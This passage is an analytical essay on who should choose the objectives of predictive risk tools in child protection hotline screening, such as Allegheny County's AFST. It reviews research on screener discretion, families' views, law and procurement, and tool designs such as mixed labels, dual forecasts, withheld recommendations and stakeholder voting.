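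Allegheny County surveyed its staff on how confident they were that the tool could assess the risk of another report or a removal. Cheng and colleagues thought it was more important to ask whether knowing those risks would help workers prevent abuse and neglect.

Random assignment can show whether a score changed a recorded outcome, but not which outcome the county should have been trying to change. With enough families, a new trial in Colorado could establish whether the score raises or lowers removals. The county would still have to decide which it wanted. Grimon and Mills point out that in the short run, better-chosen investigations could raise removals by finding more children who have to leave home, or lower them by getting help to families early enough for the children to stay.

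## Who is entitled to set the objective

The Colorado county would have to settle which objective is right, and who may decide when people disagree, before it could say whether removals should rise or fall. A judge may think a sentencing law is too harsh and apply it anyway, because the legislature had the authority to pass it. A screener may think that only present danger justifies an investigation, but accept that county leaders can tell screeners to consider the next two years as well.

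Byrne's call raises this disagreement. He saw no threat to the children's immediate safety, while the score of 19 was a forecast about the following two years. Suppose a screener takes a similar call today, the family again scores 19, and nothing the caller says suggests that a child is in danger now. Is the forecast a reason to send an investigator?

### Leaders who answer to voters

The main democratic argument for letting leaders set the objective is that voters can hold them accountable. In Allegheny County, the director of human services works for an elected chief executive. Voters who dislike how the county screens reports can vote out the executive but not the screeners.

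Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, analyse what happens when leaders lack control over the people who make the final decisions. In their model, leaders choose the algorithm *A* that maximises

*F*(*A*) = *g*(*A*) + *w*₁*ρ*₁(*A*) + … + *w_l* *ρ_l*(*A*)

Their example is an employment service that decides which jobseekers get training. Here *g* could be the number of people who find work, *ρ*₁ the fall in unemployment among women, and *w*₁ the importance leaders give to that fall. If caseworkers can ignore every recommendation, leaders have no control over *F*. In a test on a standard dataset, the people overseeing the algorithm changed the results significantly even when they could alter only a limited number of recommendations.

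Caseworkers can also defeat a goal without meaning to. Suppose the service wants half of its 100 training places to go to women. Ten caseworkers each give ten places to the clients who seem most likely to find work, and each picks seven men and three women. Women get 30 places instead of 50, and no caseworker could see the total.

A related argument for letting leaders set the objective is equal treatment. If one screener sends an investigator when the chance of danger is above 25% and another only when it is above 40%, whether a family with a 30% chance is investigated depends on who answers the phone. Leaders can set one threshold for everyone. They also see the whole budget, while a screener dealing with one report can't easily tell whether an investigator would do more good at another house.

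In practice, though, voters have little influence over a tool's objective. Few know what the AFST predicts, and candidates don't campaign on prediction targets. The ACLU points out that the developers of the first version called their threshold for selecting variables "rather arbitrary", although it could determine whether a family's behavioural health diagnoses affected its score. Leaders also have interests of their own, such as avoiding scandal and saving money. Critics of these tools doubt Tschiatschek and colleagues' assumption that leaders choose the algorithm that best fits society's values.

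Leaders could answer that their accountability, even if weak, is greater than a screener's. They can publish an objective, defend it before elected officials and change it for every family at once. This argument works well for choices that leaders make openly, such as the mandatory screen-in at 18, but poorly for a threshold that a developer picked by trial and error.

### What workers owe the person in the case

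Lipsky explained why frontline discretion survives, and later writers have asked when it is legitimate. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka worked at the front desk of an antipoverty agency while researching *When the State Meets the Street* (2017). He argues that frontline workers have to use public money efficiently, treat people fairly, respond to individual needs and show respect. Policy does not fully settle how to balance these demands, so workers have to make their own moral judgements.

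Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, draws on Lipsky and Zacka to argue that discretion is hard to avoid and also desirable, because people expect the state to respond to their circumstances. Professional duties support the same view. The US National Association of Social Workers tells its members that their primary responsibility is their clients' wellbeing, though legal obligations and duties to society can sometimes come first.

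These duties are harder to apply at a hotline. A screener usually speaks to the caller and never meets the child or the parents, and it is unclear which of them would be the client.

Workers' knowledge is also a better reason to let them judge the facts than to let them choose the objective. A worker who hears a caller hesitate may have a better idea of how much danger a child is in, but that doesn't make them better than anyone else at deciding how many needless investigations are acceptable for each child found in danger. Families also have no say in which worker they get, and Zacka himself warns that workers under pressure can become indifferent, or come to see themselves only as carers or only as enforcers.

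Workers can reply that facts and objectives are hard to separate. Suppose a mother has just left a violent partner and asked a helpline for advice, and someone reports her to the child protection hotline. An investigation might stop her from ever asking for help again. A general rule about needless investigations probably does not account for that harm, and the screener may be the only person who can notice it.

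A screener can justify an exception to the agency's policy, such as closing a mother's case because an investigation could put her and her child at greater risk, and can explain that decision. But a screener who disregards every two-year forecast is changing the policy for the whole county, which screeners have no authority to do.

### What families say about prediction

Many families bear the consequences of these decisions. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) cites an estimate that 37.4% of American children experience a child protection investigation by age 18. For Black children, the ACLU puts the figure at more than half.

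In 2018, researchers including several of the AFST's developers held workshops with 83 people, among them affected families, agency employees and service providers (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019, *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*). According to a summary by Toi Āria, a New Zealand design research group that took part, general distrust of the existing system contributed significantly to participants' discomfort with algorithms. The researchers suggested greater transparency and better communication.

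One of the workshop scenarios shows how hard that could be. Participants approved of offering young mothers supportive services such as home visits. But Chouldechova reports that they saw the offer as a threat when it told a mother that mothers like her had a one in five chance of losing their child to foster care. They were wholly opposed to any mention of a statistical tool. An agency could avoid offending mothers by using the tool without telling them, but they would then have no chance to object to it.

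In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) worked independently of any agency and asked whether agencies should use predictive models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people. At least 14 were parents affected by the child welfare system, 20 had worked for a child protection agency or trained in child social work, and some had experience of both sides. Each workshop began with ten minutes on how the models work, followed by an hour of discussion and a 20-minute design exercise.

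Nineteen of the 32 people who answered a survey question thought current models would not improve outcomes, five thought they would and eight were neutral. Many expected the models to increase surveillance of poor, Black and Latino families. A mother whose child had gone into foster care said parents already fighting the agency would now have to "fight this computer system".

Some participants thought the models were measuring the wrong party. One longtime worker said that six open cases on a family's record meant the agency had failed to help six times. Others proposed using the same data to evaluate caseworkers and foster homes, or to advise teachers and doctors when *not* to report a family. Several would accept using predictions to decide who gets housing or childcare, though some feared that this would also draw more families into the system.

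A few saw some benefit in current models. One thought a tool with the right data could reduce caseworkers' bias while larger reforms were under way.

These workshops can't show what affected families in general want. The researchers recruited over a third of the participants through an organisation for affected parents, excluded anyone under 18 and found few people who had grown up in foster care. Children have the most to lose if an agency misses abuse, and their interests can conflict with their parents'. But former foster children would not necessarily favour more intervention, since children can be abused in foster care too. Davene Roseborough, whose story opens Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), suffered physical and sexual abuse in New York foster homes between the ages of eight and 18.

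An agency might also object that a parent accused of neglect shouldn't decide what counts as grounds for an investigation. That is a reason to deny parents a veto in their own cases, but not a reason to exclude them from debating the general rule. Drivers vote on speed limits even though police will stop some of them for speeding. In a study described in Iowa Now's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026), Aislinn Conrad, a social work researcher and former child protection investigator, recommends that families both have a say in how agencies use AI and be able to contest decisions about themselves.

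Opposition to prediction itself is harder to include. If a county asks parents whether its tool should predict removals or injuries, parents who want no tool have no option to choose. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised and blocked an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system. But abandoning a tool leaves decisions to the same agency staff as before. In Stapleton and colleagues' survey, 26 participants did not trust child protection agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did.

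### The purpose written in law

Another position is that the tool should serve the purposes of the governing statute, because leaders and workers have power over families only through that statute. On this view, nobody's preference counts for its own sake. Pennsylvania's Child Protective Services Law aims to protect children from further abuse and to preserve family life where appropriate. It also directs counties to assess the risk of harm and give priority to the children most at risk.

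Neither a low override rate nor an accurate forecast of removals is an objective under the statute, and a supervisor has no statutory reason to accept a score to avoid paperwork. Sometimes the law is specific enough to settle a dispute. For example, Medicare's test for nursing-facility stays depends on what the individual patient needs.

Child protection law tells agencies both to protect children and to preserve families. The federal Adoption and Safe Families Act of 1997 makes the child's health and safety the "paramount concern" when agencies try to keep a family together, but it doesn't specify how likely or how serious a harm must be to justify an investigation. In practice, the agency's leadership usually decides that. Relying on the law could therefore return the choice of objective to leaders. But leaders who rely on a statute have to defend their choice in its terms, and a court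 or legislature can correct them.

### Choosing a target as making policy

In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue that government agencies often set objectives without noticing. They buy a prediction tool much as they buy other goods. Procurement rules promote low prices and fair competition, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge the result. But whoever designs the tool makes policy choices when deciding what to predict and which errors matter more.

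Under US federal law, agencies making policy generally have to give reasons and let the public comment, and courts can strike down decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". But contracts and internal management are largely exempt from these procedures, so a policy choice inside a purchased tool can escape them. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such choices as policymaking, with expert deliberation, public participation and political oversight.

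The US Department of Agriculture used a fraud-detection system to monitor shops that accepted food stamps. In 2002 it disqualified several grocers who served mostly Muslim East African communities, after the system flagged large purchases made minutes apart and payments in whole dollars. But the customers often shopped in groups, ordered halal meat by the dollar and sometimes bought a whole goat to freeze. The designers had assumed that honest customers everywhere shop in similar ways, and families lost shops that met their religious needs.

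Agencies often know little about the algorithmic tools they have bought. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the program was supposed to solve or how to measure its success. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Johnson, Eslami and colleagues (2024), who studied AI procurement by US cities, report that AI tools still usually come from outside suppliers.

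Every form and computer system involves hundreds of small choices, and public hearings on all of them would bring an agency's work to a halt, so agencies need a way to pick out the choices that matter. One option is to change a choice and see which families the tool then treats differently, as the ACLU did in its audit. By that test, showing only the highest score in a household is a policy choice.

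A public process can also be an empty formality. *What is Legitimate Decision Support? (2022)* proposes two conditions for legitimate decision support. The provider's justification must convince the people it is addressed to, and the provider must seek out as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. The first condition would be easy to meet if the developers had to convince only the county's leaders. The county's record on the second is mixed. It held public meetings and commissioned an ethical review, but had not commented on the ACLU's audit by the time the audit came out.

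### Aims that politics leaves vague

In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, the economist Diane Coyle argues that forcing governments to state their objectives has a drawback, because many policies are compromises between people with different goals. People who disagree about whether prison is for punishment or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. Politicians can design an emergency loan scheme for businesses without deciding whether its ultimate aim is to save jobs or to get the money back. But an algorithm that allocates the loans needs an objective, so somebody has to choose between those aims or weight them.

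Coyle and Weller write in *'Explaining' machine learning reveals policy challenges* (2020) that some of the hardest problems raised by demands for explainable AI concern the accountability of the organisations that use it, rather than the technology. An engineer can explain how a model optimises for an objective without being able to say why the government chose that objective.

Coyle's main example is the algorithm that produced British school grades when the pandemic stopped exams in 2020. It was meant to prevent grade inflation, but the government had not said so publicly beforehand. The algorithm relied mostly on each school's past results, so it marked down excellent pupils at schools that had usually done badly. It also exempted small classes, and this benefited private schools. After a few days of protest, the government used teachers' predicted grades instead. Coyle writes that statisticians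 might have warned of these effects if they had known the aim.

That example also supports stating aims early. When staff decide without a tool, their objectives are hidden too, and usually for longer. Before 2016, two Allegheny screeners could have disagreed widely for years about how bad a needless investigation was without either of them, or their manager, finding out. Manley (2020), in *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making*, describes a more open approach in Durham, England, where police helped develop a tool whose designers explicitly treated wrongly releasing someone who then commits a violent crime as worse than wrongly holding someone who would not have reoffended. The tool makes about twice as many errors of the second kind, and anyone who thinks that ratio is wrong can argue against it.

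Coyle accepts that more openness about objectives might eventually be good for democracy, but warns that it would be uncomfortable. Vague aims let opponents work together, which is valuable when they would otherwise do nothing. At a hotline, though, vague aims lead to inconsistent decisions that harm families, who took no part in the compromise.

Using a model also does not guarantee that an agency will state its aims. Developers have to specify a target, but leaders can still describe it loosely, as Allegheny County's leaders have on the department's web pages.

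### The argument against predicting at all

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) goes further than calling for a better process. It defines *predictive optimisation* as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. For example, a college is using predictive optimisation if it ranks applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not if it admits everyone above a set test score or trains a model to copy its admissions officers.

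Wang and colleagues identify seven recurring problems. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, targets differ from what people care about, and training data rarely match the setting where an agency uses the tool. Social outcomes are hard to predict, technical changes can't remove unequal performance between groups, people can't effectively contest decisions, and some learn to game the system. They checked eight prominent tools and found at least partial evidence of all seven problems in every one. In the AFST, they found concrete evidence of six and partial evidence of the remaining one.

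Wang and colleagues conclude that such tools should be presumed illegitimate unless the people deploying them can show otherwise. Civil rights groups now have to prove harm after an agency has adopted a tool. Under Wang and colleagues' proposal, developers and agencies would have to justify the tool first, and would face a higher standard when the stakes are high and people can't go elsewhere. Families can't choose another child protection agency, so a tool used at its hotline would face a high standard.

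The AFST only partly fits Wang and colleagues' definition, because screeners combine the score with other information. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their criticisms apply less strongly to such tools. The Colorado trial also suggests that some agencies could meet the burden of proof, since its tool seems to have reduced harm to children despite having several of the seven problems.

An agency that rejects prediction should also have to justify what it does instead. Wang and colleagues argue that power over people always needs justification, and a screener working without a tool has the same power over families. They describe unaided human judgement as noisy, biased and arbitrary, since it requires no statement of goals. They also accept that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms.

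One alternative to ranking people by a model's predictions is to decide by categories. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American authorities gave vaccine priority to groups such as older people and healthcare workers, though they could have used a model to rank everyone by their risk of dying. People could understand the categories, argue about them and plan ahead. The authorities could also reward healthcare workers for the risks they had taken, which a forecast of deaths would have left out.

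A hotline could investigate every report that alleges drug use around a child under three. Parents and screeners could read that rule and object to it. But it would treat a first report and a tenth alike, ignoring the long family histories that the developers wanted the AFST to bring out.

### Present danger or the next two years

These arguments do not all support the same decision when a family scores 19 and the caller describes no present danger. In Pennsylvania, general protective services exist to prevent potential harm to children, for example those without proper care, so screeners can't say that the law makes future harm irrelevant. Leaders can therefore tell screeners to consider future harm, and have good reasons to apply the same period to every family. Some screeners may believe that their job is only to deal with present danger, but that belief doesn't entitle them to apply a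 different rule.

The law's concern with future harm does not make removal the right thing to predict. A forecast of removal should count only as far as it is evidence of harm to the child, and the evidence linking the two is incomplete. The county also could have asked for a 90-day forecast instead of a two-year one, and it should explain to the public why it chose the longer period.

Families can fairly ask what an investigation would achieve, since a forecast that a child will be removed doesn't show whether investigating would help. If the likely trouble is a year away, the parents may need childcare or drug treatment more than a home inspection. Many of Stapleton and colleagues' participants would have preferred that kind of help.

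Using the forecast is easiest to justify when the report already gives legal grounds for an investigation and the screener is unsure whether to open one, because it then helps the county choose among families it is entitled to investigate. It is hardest to justify when the report gives no such grounds, since a family's old records do not show that anyone has done something wrong now. The report in Byrne's case did not meet the legal minimum, so under this approach he would have closed it, perhaps with an offer of help that the mother was free to refuse. She might well have refused, and her children would have stayed in the home from which the county removed them that February. Anyone who defends the restriction has to accept that it will sometimes leave children in homes like that one.

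### Who has the last word in law

Existing laws mostly require a person to make or review the final decision, and do not specify what objective the tool should serve. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI systems. Washington State allows public agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

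The EU's AI Act is more detailed. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. Organisations that use the systems must give this job to people with the necessary training and authority. But an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

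Some US states reserve decisions about medical coverage for clinicians. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to decide that care is not medically necessary. Any AI tool the insurer uses must also use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just data about groups. The law therefore limits what the tool's recommendation can depend on, as well as who makes the final decision. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review such denials individually. But federal law largely overrides state law for Medicare Advantage plans, so these rules would probably not protect patients like Gene Lokken.

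Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that giving a person the final decision may not protect anyone. People often follow wrong recommendations and reject correct ones. Explanations don't reliably help, and can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and jailed them.

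Giving a tool's users the formal final say also makes it easier to adopt a bad tool and harder to blame the people who chose it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, better safeguards are needed than a judge's discretion.

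Defector reports that New York City's child protection agency similarly sees no need for public oversight of its algorithms because they only prioritise cases for staff to review and do not make final decisions. But the order of review affects which families get the closest attention, and the staff who review the cases did not choose the 279 variables behind the original risk score.

Part of Green's evidence depends on knowing which decisions were right, which is often in dispute when a tool's target leaves something out. He also argues that an agency should change or abandon a tool that ignores essential considerations, because people can't reliably add them back. The Colorado trial is evidence against that argument. The tool there ignored the new allegation, but teams that considered both the allegation and the score seem to have protected children better than teams without the score. His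 point about blame still applies, because leaders who chose the target and the cut-off should answer for those choices even if every screener uses the score well.

Green proposes that agencies justify a tool in writing before using it, including evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. Under this proposal, Allegheny County would have had to explain before August 2016 why a possible removal within two years was a reason to investigate a family. It would have struggled to show that its screeners could recognise a misleading score, because the evidence comes from mistakes the tool made after the county began using it. An agency without such evidence would first need permission for a limited trial, and someone would have to decide which outcome the trial should measure.

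## Ways to design a tool when objectives conflict

An agency that gets approval for a trial still has to choose which kind of tool to test. Developers can change what a tool predicts, what it shows and when it shows nothing, and each choice favours someone's objective. The hardest case for any of these designs is a family that scores 19 when the caller describes no present danger.

### Learning from decisions that screeners agree on

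De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using their estimate of where screeners agree to change the labels. They count screeners as agreeing when their model of past decisions gives a chance of investigation above 95% or below 5% and many screeners' decisions support that prediction. Otherwise the model could mistake the habits of one person on the night shift for agreement. Each case then gets the label

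*Y^A* = *D* if screeners consistently agree, and *Y* otherwise

where *D* is the screener's decision and *Y* records whether a removal followed. Developers train the final tool on these mixed labels.

Suppose screeners almost always investigate when a parent of a toddler has a long history of drug use, but courts seldom remove the child. A model trained on removals learns to give such families low scores, while one trained on the mixed labels learns to give them high scores. The method also supplies labels for reports that screeners consistently close, for which the county has no record of what an investigation would have led to. Developers who trust screeners' judgement only about which reports to investigate, or only about which to close, can copy just the agreed decisions of that kind.

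The researchers tested the method on 46,544 Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2014, before the county had a tool. They withheld from the training data whether the investigator substantiated the allegation and whether the agency offered the family services. They then looked at the quarter of investigated cases that each model scored highest. A model trained on screeners' decisions was much better than one trained on removals at identifying substantiated cases and families offered services, but much worse at identifying removals. The model with mixed labels was considerably better than the removal model on substantiation and services, and about as good at identifying removals.

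This is good evidence that screeners notice kinds of risk that don't appear in removal records. But the test covered only investigated cases, so it could not show whether screeners were right about the reports they consistently closed. Agency staff also decide which allegations to substantiate and which families to offer services, so these outcomes may reflect some of the same assumptions that screeners make.

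The method depends on agreement among experts being a sign of correctness, but experts can also agree because they share a prejudice. To test the effect of this, the researchers used hospital emergency records to simulate 20 experts deciding which patients needed priority. They measured how often each model gave a patient who needed priority a higher score than one who did not. A model trained only on the recorded outcome, hospitalisation, did so about 80% of the time. A model trained on mixed labels did so 82% of the time when half of the experts turned away every woman, 81% when all of them turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, and 60% when all of them turned away every woman.

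The method therefore filters out many prejudices but reproduces the near-unanimous ones, which an office may be least likely to notice in itself. The researchers suggest checking how much the new labels change each group's selection rate, and treating a large change as a warning sign. A large change can also be a correction, as it would have been for the health-cost algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs. The change was small in the Allegheny data, where calls involving a Black child made up 48.8% of the highest-scoring quarter under the removal model and 50.0% under mixed labels. The researchers still do not recommend using the method at a hotline without a broader assessment.

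Mixed labels serve the objective that workers share, which may be the one leaders wanted to change. Allegheny's developers, for example, wanted the AFST to draw screeners' attention to long family histories. If screeners nearly always close reports with no present danger, the method labels those closures as correct and lowers the scores of similar families. The family that scored 19 might then score 9, and the tool would serve the screeners' objective without anyone having decided that it should.

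One variant trains the tool only on cases where screeners disagree and gives no score where they agree. This keeps their shared prejudice out of the score, although screeners can still act on it.

### Showing short-term and long-term risk separately

Developers could train one model to predict a serious injury within 90 days and another to predict removal within two years, instead of combining the objectives in one label. The screener would see both forecasts and decide how much each should count. Version 1 of the AFST contained two models, but it showed screeners only the highest score.

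In a simple version of the screener's decision, an investigation is justified when

*a* × *p_short* + *b* × *p_long* > *c*

where *p_short* and *p_long* are the two forecasts, *a* and *b* are the weights the screener gives them, and *c* is the burden of an investigation. Suppose one family has a 6% chance of a serious injury within 90 days and a 10% chance of a removal within two years, while another has chances of 1% and 40%. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 1, the first family comes out ahead, by 0.70 to 0.50. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the second does, by 0.42 to 0.22. A single score has to build in one set of weights, and the screener cannot see which.

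Two forecasts would also make overrides easier to interpret. If a screener regularly closes reports with high long-term risk but low short-term risk, this is more likely to reflect a different goal than poor judgement. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest inferring frontline workers' values from their decisions in this way and comparing them with the values leaders intended. But if each screener chooses how to weight the two forecasts, similar families will get different treatment depending on who answers the phone. Leaders could publish default weights and ask screeners to give a reason for departing from them, but this would bring back some of the pressures of an override rule.

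The evidence for this design is indirect. Kawakami and colleagues showed Allegheny's hotline staff a sketch with a curve around the score to show its uncertainty. Two supervisors said they would ignore the curve and use its peak, and one screener expected to be more confused. Staff responded better to a sketch that listed what was unusual about a case, such as a report that named no perpetrator. Six of the eight people who saw a display of what the tool had and had not considered thought it would help. These reactions suggest that staff would use a second forecast only if it answered a question they already ask. The researchers built no working prototype, so nobody knows whether any of these displays would improve decisions.

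A short-term model would also be hard to train. Serious injuries within 90 days are rare, and hospital records miss harm that never leads to a visit. If the short-term forecast were much less accurate than the long-term one, showing them side by side could make them seem equally reliable.

### Staying silent in uncertain cases

McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding a recommendation when the tool's prediction is least certain. The tool still calculates a risk for every family. It recommends investigating when the risk is high and not investigating when it is low, but gives no recommendation in between. The aim is to free workers from pressure to agree with the tool in the cases where their own information is most useful.

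Suppose the tool gives 100 families a middling 30% risk of danger. After speaking to the callers, a screener correctly judges that the risk is 20% for half of the families and 40% for the rest. As in the earlier example, a missed danger is three times as bad as a needless investigation, so the threshold for investigating should be 25%. But fear of contradicting a recommendation lowers the screener's threshold to about 17%. If the tool recommends investigating all 100 families, the screener does, and 70 of the investigations are needless, a loss of 70.

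If the tool shows nothing, the screener investigates only the 50 families at 40%. Thirty of those investigations are needless, and the screener misses ten children in danger among the other 50. The loss is 30 + 10 × 3 = 60, so showing nothing is better.

But the screener may have needed the tool to know that the risk was 30%. Without it, the screener might estimate every family's risk at below 25% and close all 100 reports, which would leave 30 children in danger, a loss of 90. Staff lose less information if they know that the tool hides a score only when the risk is middling. But for a worker who feels no pressure to agree with the tool, hiding a score can only make decisions worse.

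McLaughlin and Spiess prove that some rule that lets the tool withhold a recommendation does at least as well as either the worker or the tool alone, provided that withholding one puts no pressure on the worker. This guarantee is modest, since a tool that never makes a recommendation already matches the worker alone. They also show that when workers fear contradicting a particular recommendation, the tool should generally give it less often. For example, a hotline where staff feared closing flagged cases would flag fewer cases. These results come from a theoretical model, and the paper includes no experiment.

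Withholding middling scores gives the worker's objective more influence, but only in those cases. Allegheny already has no default for such scores, and its staff mostly disregard them. A score of 19 is not middling, and the dispute over it is about what the tool should predict, which this design does not address.

### Designing advice for a worker with other aims

In the latest version of their work on complementarity, McLaughlin and Spiess allow for a worker whose aims differ from the designer's. Their example is a manager who prefers to hire people they get along with, even when those people are less likely to be good at the job. The designer chooses when to recommend hiring, when to recommend not hiring and when to say nothing. If advice never pushes people in the opposite direction, then

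final decision = *R* if there is a recommendation and the worker follows it, and *A* otherwise

where *R* is the recommendation and *A* is what the worker would have done without one. Advice makes a difference only when the worker would follow it and would otherwise have decided differently. The designer should therefore concentrate on cases where workers make mistakes and accept correction, instead of recommending whatever the tool would do by itself.

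They tested this idea online with 1,083 people, who each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted but not the applicant's personality type, which was the algorithm's only input. All of the engineering applicants, 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants were good hires. Someone who made the best use of either role or personality type alone could get 76% of decisions right.

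Without advice, participants got 69.5% of hiring decisions right. One algorithm gave the recommendations that would have been most accurate if participants had always followed them, and its users got 76.2% right. A second was designed to give the best advice on everyone except the engineers, because participants could see for themselves that they should hire the engineers. Its users got 81.6% right, even though they rejected its advice more often (in 25.6% of decisions, compared with 19.7%), so a manager who chose the tool with fewer overrides would have chosen the one that helped users less.

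Two other algorithms gave no advice on some applicants, and their users got 78.8% and 80.1% right. The difference between 80.1% and 81.6% could have been due to chance, so withholding advice had no clear advantage over well-aimed advice in this task.

Participants in the experiment could win a bonus only by making the choice the designer considered correct, so it did not test conflicting aims. At a hotline, a tool designed this way would serve whoever set the designer's objective. If leaders wanted more attention to long-term risk, the tool could recommend investigations mainly for reports that screeners tend to close but would investigate if advised to. The family at 19 might get no recommendation if experience showed that screeners would reject it.

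Such advice would no longer simply report the tool's prediction, and it would mislead workers who thought it did. The experiment's participants could see which personality types led to which recommendation. Allegheny has deliberately told its staff little about how the AFST works, so the county would have to change that policy or risk manipulating the people it wants to help.

### Putting the rules to a vote

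In *WeBuildAI*, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) let people with different objectives vote on an algorithm's choices. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose dispatchers decide which local organisation receives each food donation. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but poorer neighbourhoods may be further away.

Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the nonprofit's staff took part. Participants either wrote their own scoring rules or compared pairs of possible recipients, and a computer modelled their preferences from those comparisons. Participants then checked whether the model matched their beliefs.

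When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients. A voting method called the Borda count turns the rankings into points. With *n* options, first place earns *n* − 1 points, second place *n* − 2, and so on down to zero. Votes are weighted by group, and the participants gave the nonprofit's staff nearly half of the voting power. The dispatcher sees the recipients with the most points and makes the final choice.

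Participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs, and they saw the process as fairer because they had taken part. When the researchers applied the algorithm to past donations, it sent more food to poorer areas than the dispatchers had, without making trips much longer. The exercise also helped the nonprofit notice inconsistencies in its decisions. These results support voting where people broadly share a purpose but disagree about how to balance its parts.

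Child welfare screening is harder because some people object on principle to using a forecast as grounds for an investigation. Suppose a hotline can investigate one more family and has three to choose from. Family A has a high forecast but no present danger, family B has signs of present danger but few records, and family C is in between on both. Three voters care most about the forecast and rank the families A, C, B. Two care most about present danger and rank them B, C, A. If each first place earns 2 points and each second place earns 1, A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, C gets 3 + 2 = 5 and B gets 2 × 2 = 4, so the investigator goes to family A.

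The two voters who put that family last may have meant that its case was less urgent, or that the county had no right to investigate it at all. Either view produces the same ranking, so the points cannot show which one they held. Averaging weights has a similar effect. If one side wants the forecast to count fully and the other thinks it should never count, averaging produces a tool that counts it at half strength, which neither side proposed.

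An agency could reduce this problem by first deciding which reports it may investigate, then voting only on priorities among those. A legislature, a court or accountable leaders would still have to make the first decision. Someone also has to decide how much each group's vote counts, and affected families could lose every vote if agency staff held most of the voting power.

Frontline workers can also undo a compromise after the vote, even if they change few of the algorithm's recommendations. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest showing workers running totals for the whole organisation. A dispatcher could then see, for example, whether one area was getting most of the food, although the totals help only workers who accept the agreed goal.

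### Designing the measures with workers

Before changing the model, an agency could also ask workers what a good decision would look like. Kawakami and colleagues showed Allegheny staff a measure that treated a decision to investigate as right if the child was later removed or reported again. A screener objected that an investigation is supposed to prevent both. If an investigator got a parent into drug treatment and nobody reported the family again, this measure would count the decision to investigate as an error.

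Staff proposed giving credit when a family received services and comparing screeners' recommendations with supervisors' final decisions. One supervisor wanted more positive feedback because the feedback staff currently received on their performance was mostly negative. These ideas, combined with the 90-day limit the same supervisor suggested, would produce a measure much closer to what hotline workers are trying to achieve.

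Four of the six staff who discussed private feedback on their own decisions expected it to be at least somewhat helpful. But some feared that managers would use it against them, even when the researchers asked them to imagine that nobody else would see it. An agency could agree in advance which figures are for learning and which are for judging performance. Without that agreement, staff have a reason to propose measures that make them look good.

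Measures designed only by workers can also leave out families' interests. For example, giving screeners credit when families receive services could reward them for investigating a family that had asked for childcare and could have received it without an investigation. Comparing screeners' decisions with supervisors' decisions shows whether they agree, but both may be wrong.

When leaders want to use a prediction target to change how people work, Kawakami and colleagues recommend that developers and workers first agree on which parts of the work need improving. In Allegheny, that would have meant talking to screeners about families whose reports they had repeatedly closed, before training a model to draw attention to such families. The screeners might have accepted the problem and suggested another remedy, such as a second review after a family's third report.

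*The Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), by Anna Kawakami and colleagues, provides a process for such discussions before an agency commits to a tool. The researchers developed it with leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates from four US public agencies and three advocacy groups. Participants work through questions about the tool's goals and intended use, its social and legal effects, the limits of the data and models, and how the organisation would govern it. They then decide whether to go ahead and under what conditions.

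The guidebook is useful mainly because a county that learns before signing a contract that its leaders and screeners want different outcomes can still change the target or drop the project. People in these different positions were able to agree on which questions to ask when the guidebook was developed, but that doesn't show that agencies make better decisions after asking them. Leaders who run the discussion can also ignore what they hear and buy the tool they had already chosen.

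### Spending the money on services

If the decision is not to build a predictive tool, the agency can spend the money on help such as childcare, drug treatment or cash, or on more caseworkers. Many parents object to prediction but would accept help offered without surveillance. Screeners would keep deciding from the call and the records, so their own objectives would prevail at the hotline.

The money saved is small. The Colorado tool cost about $280,000 for two years, which would pay for two extra caseworkers over that period if each costs an agency $70,000 a year.

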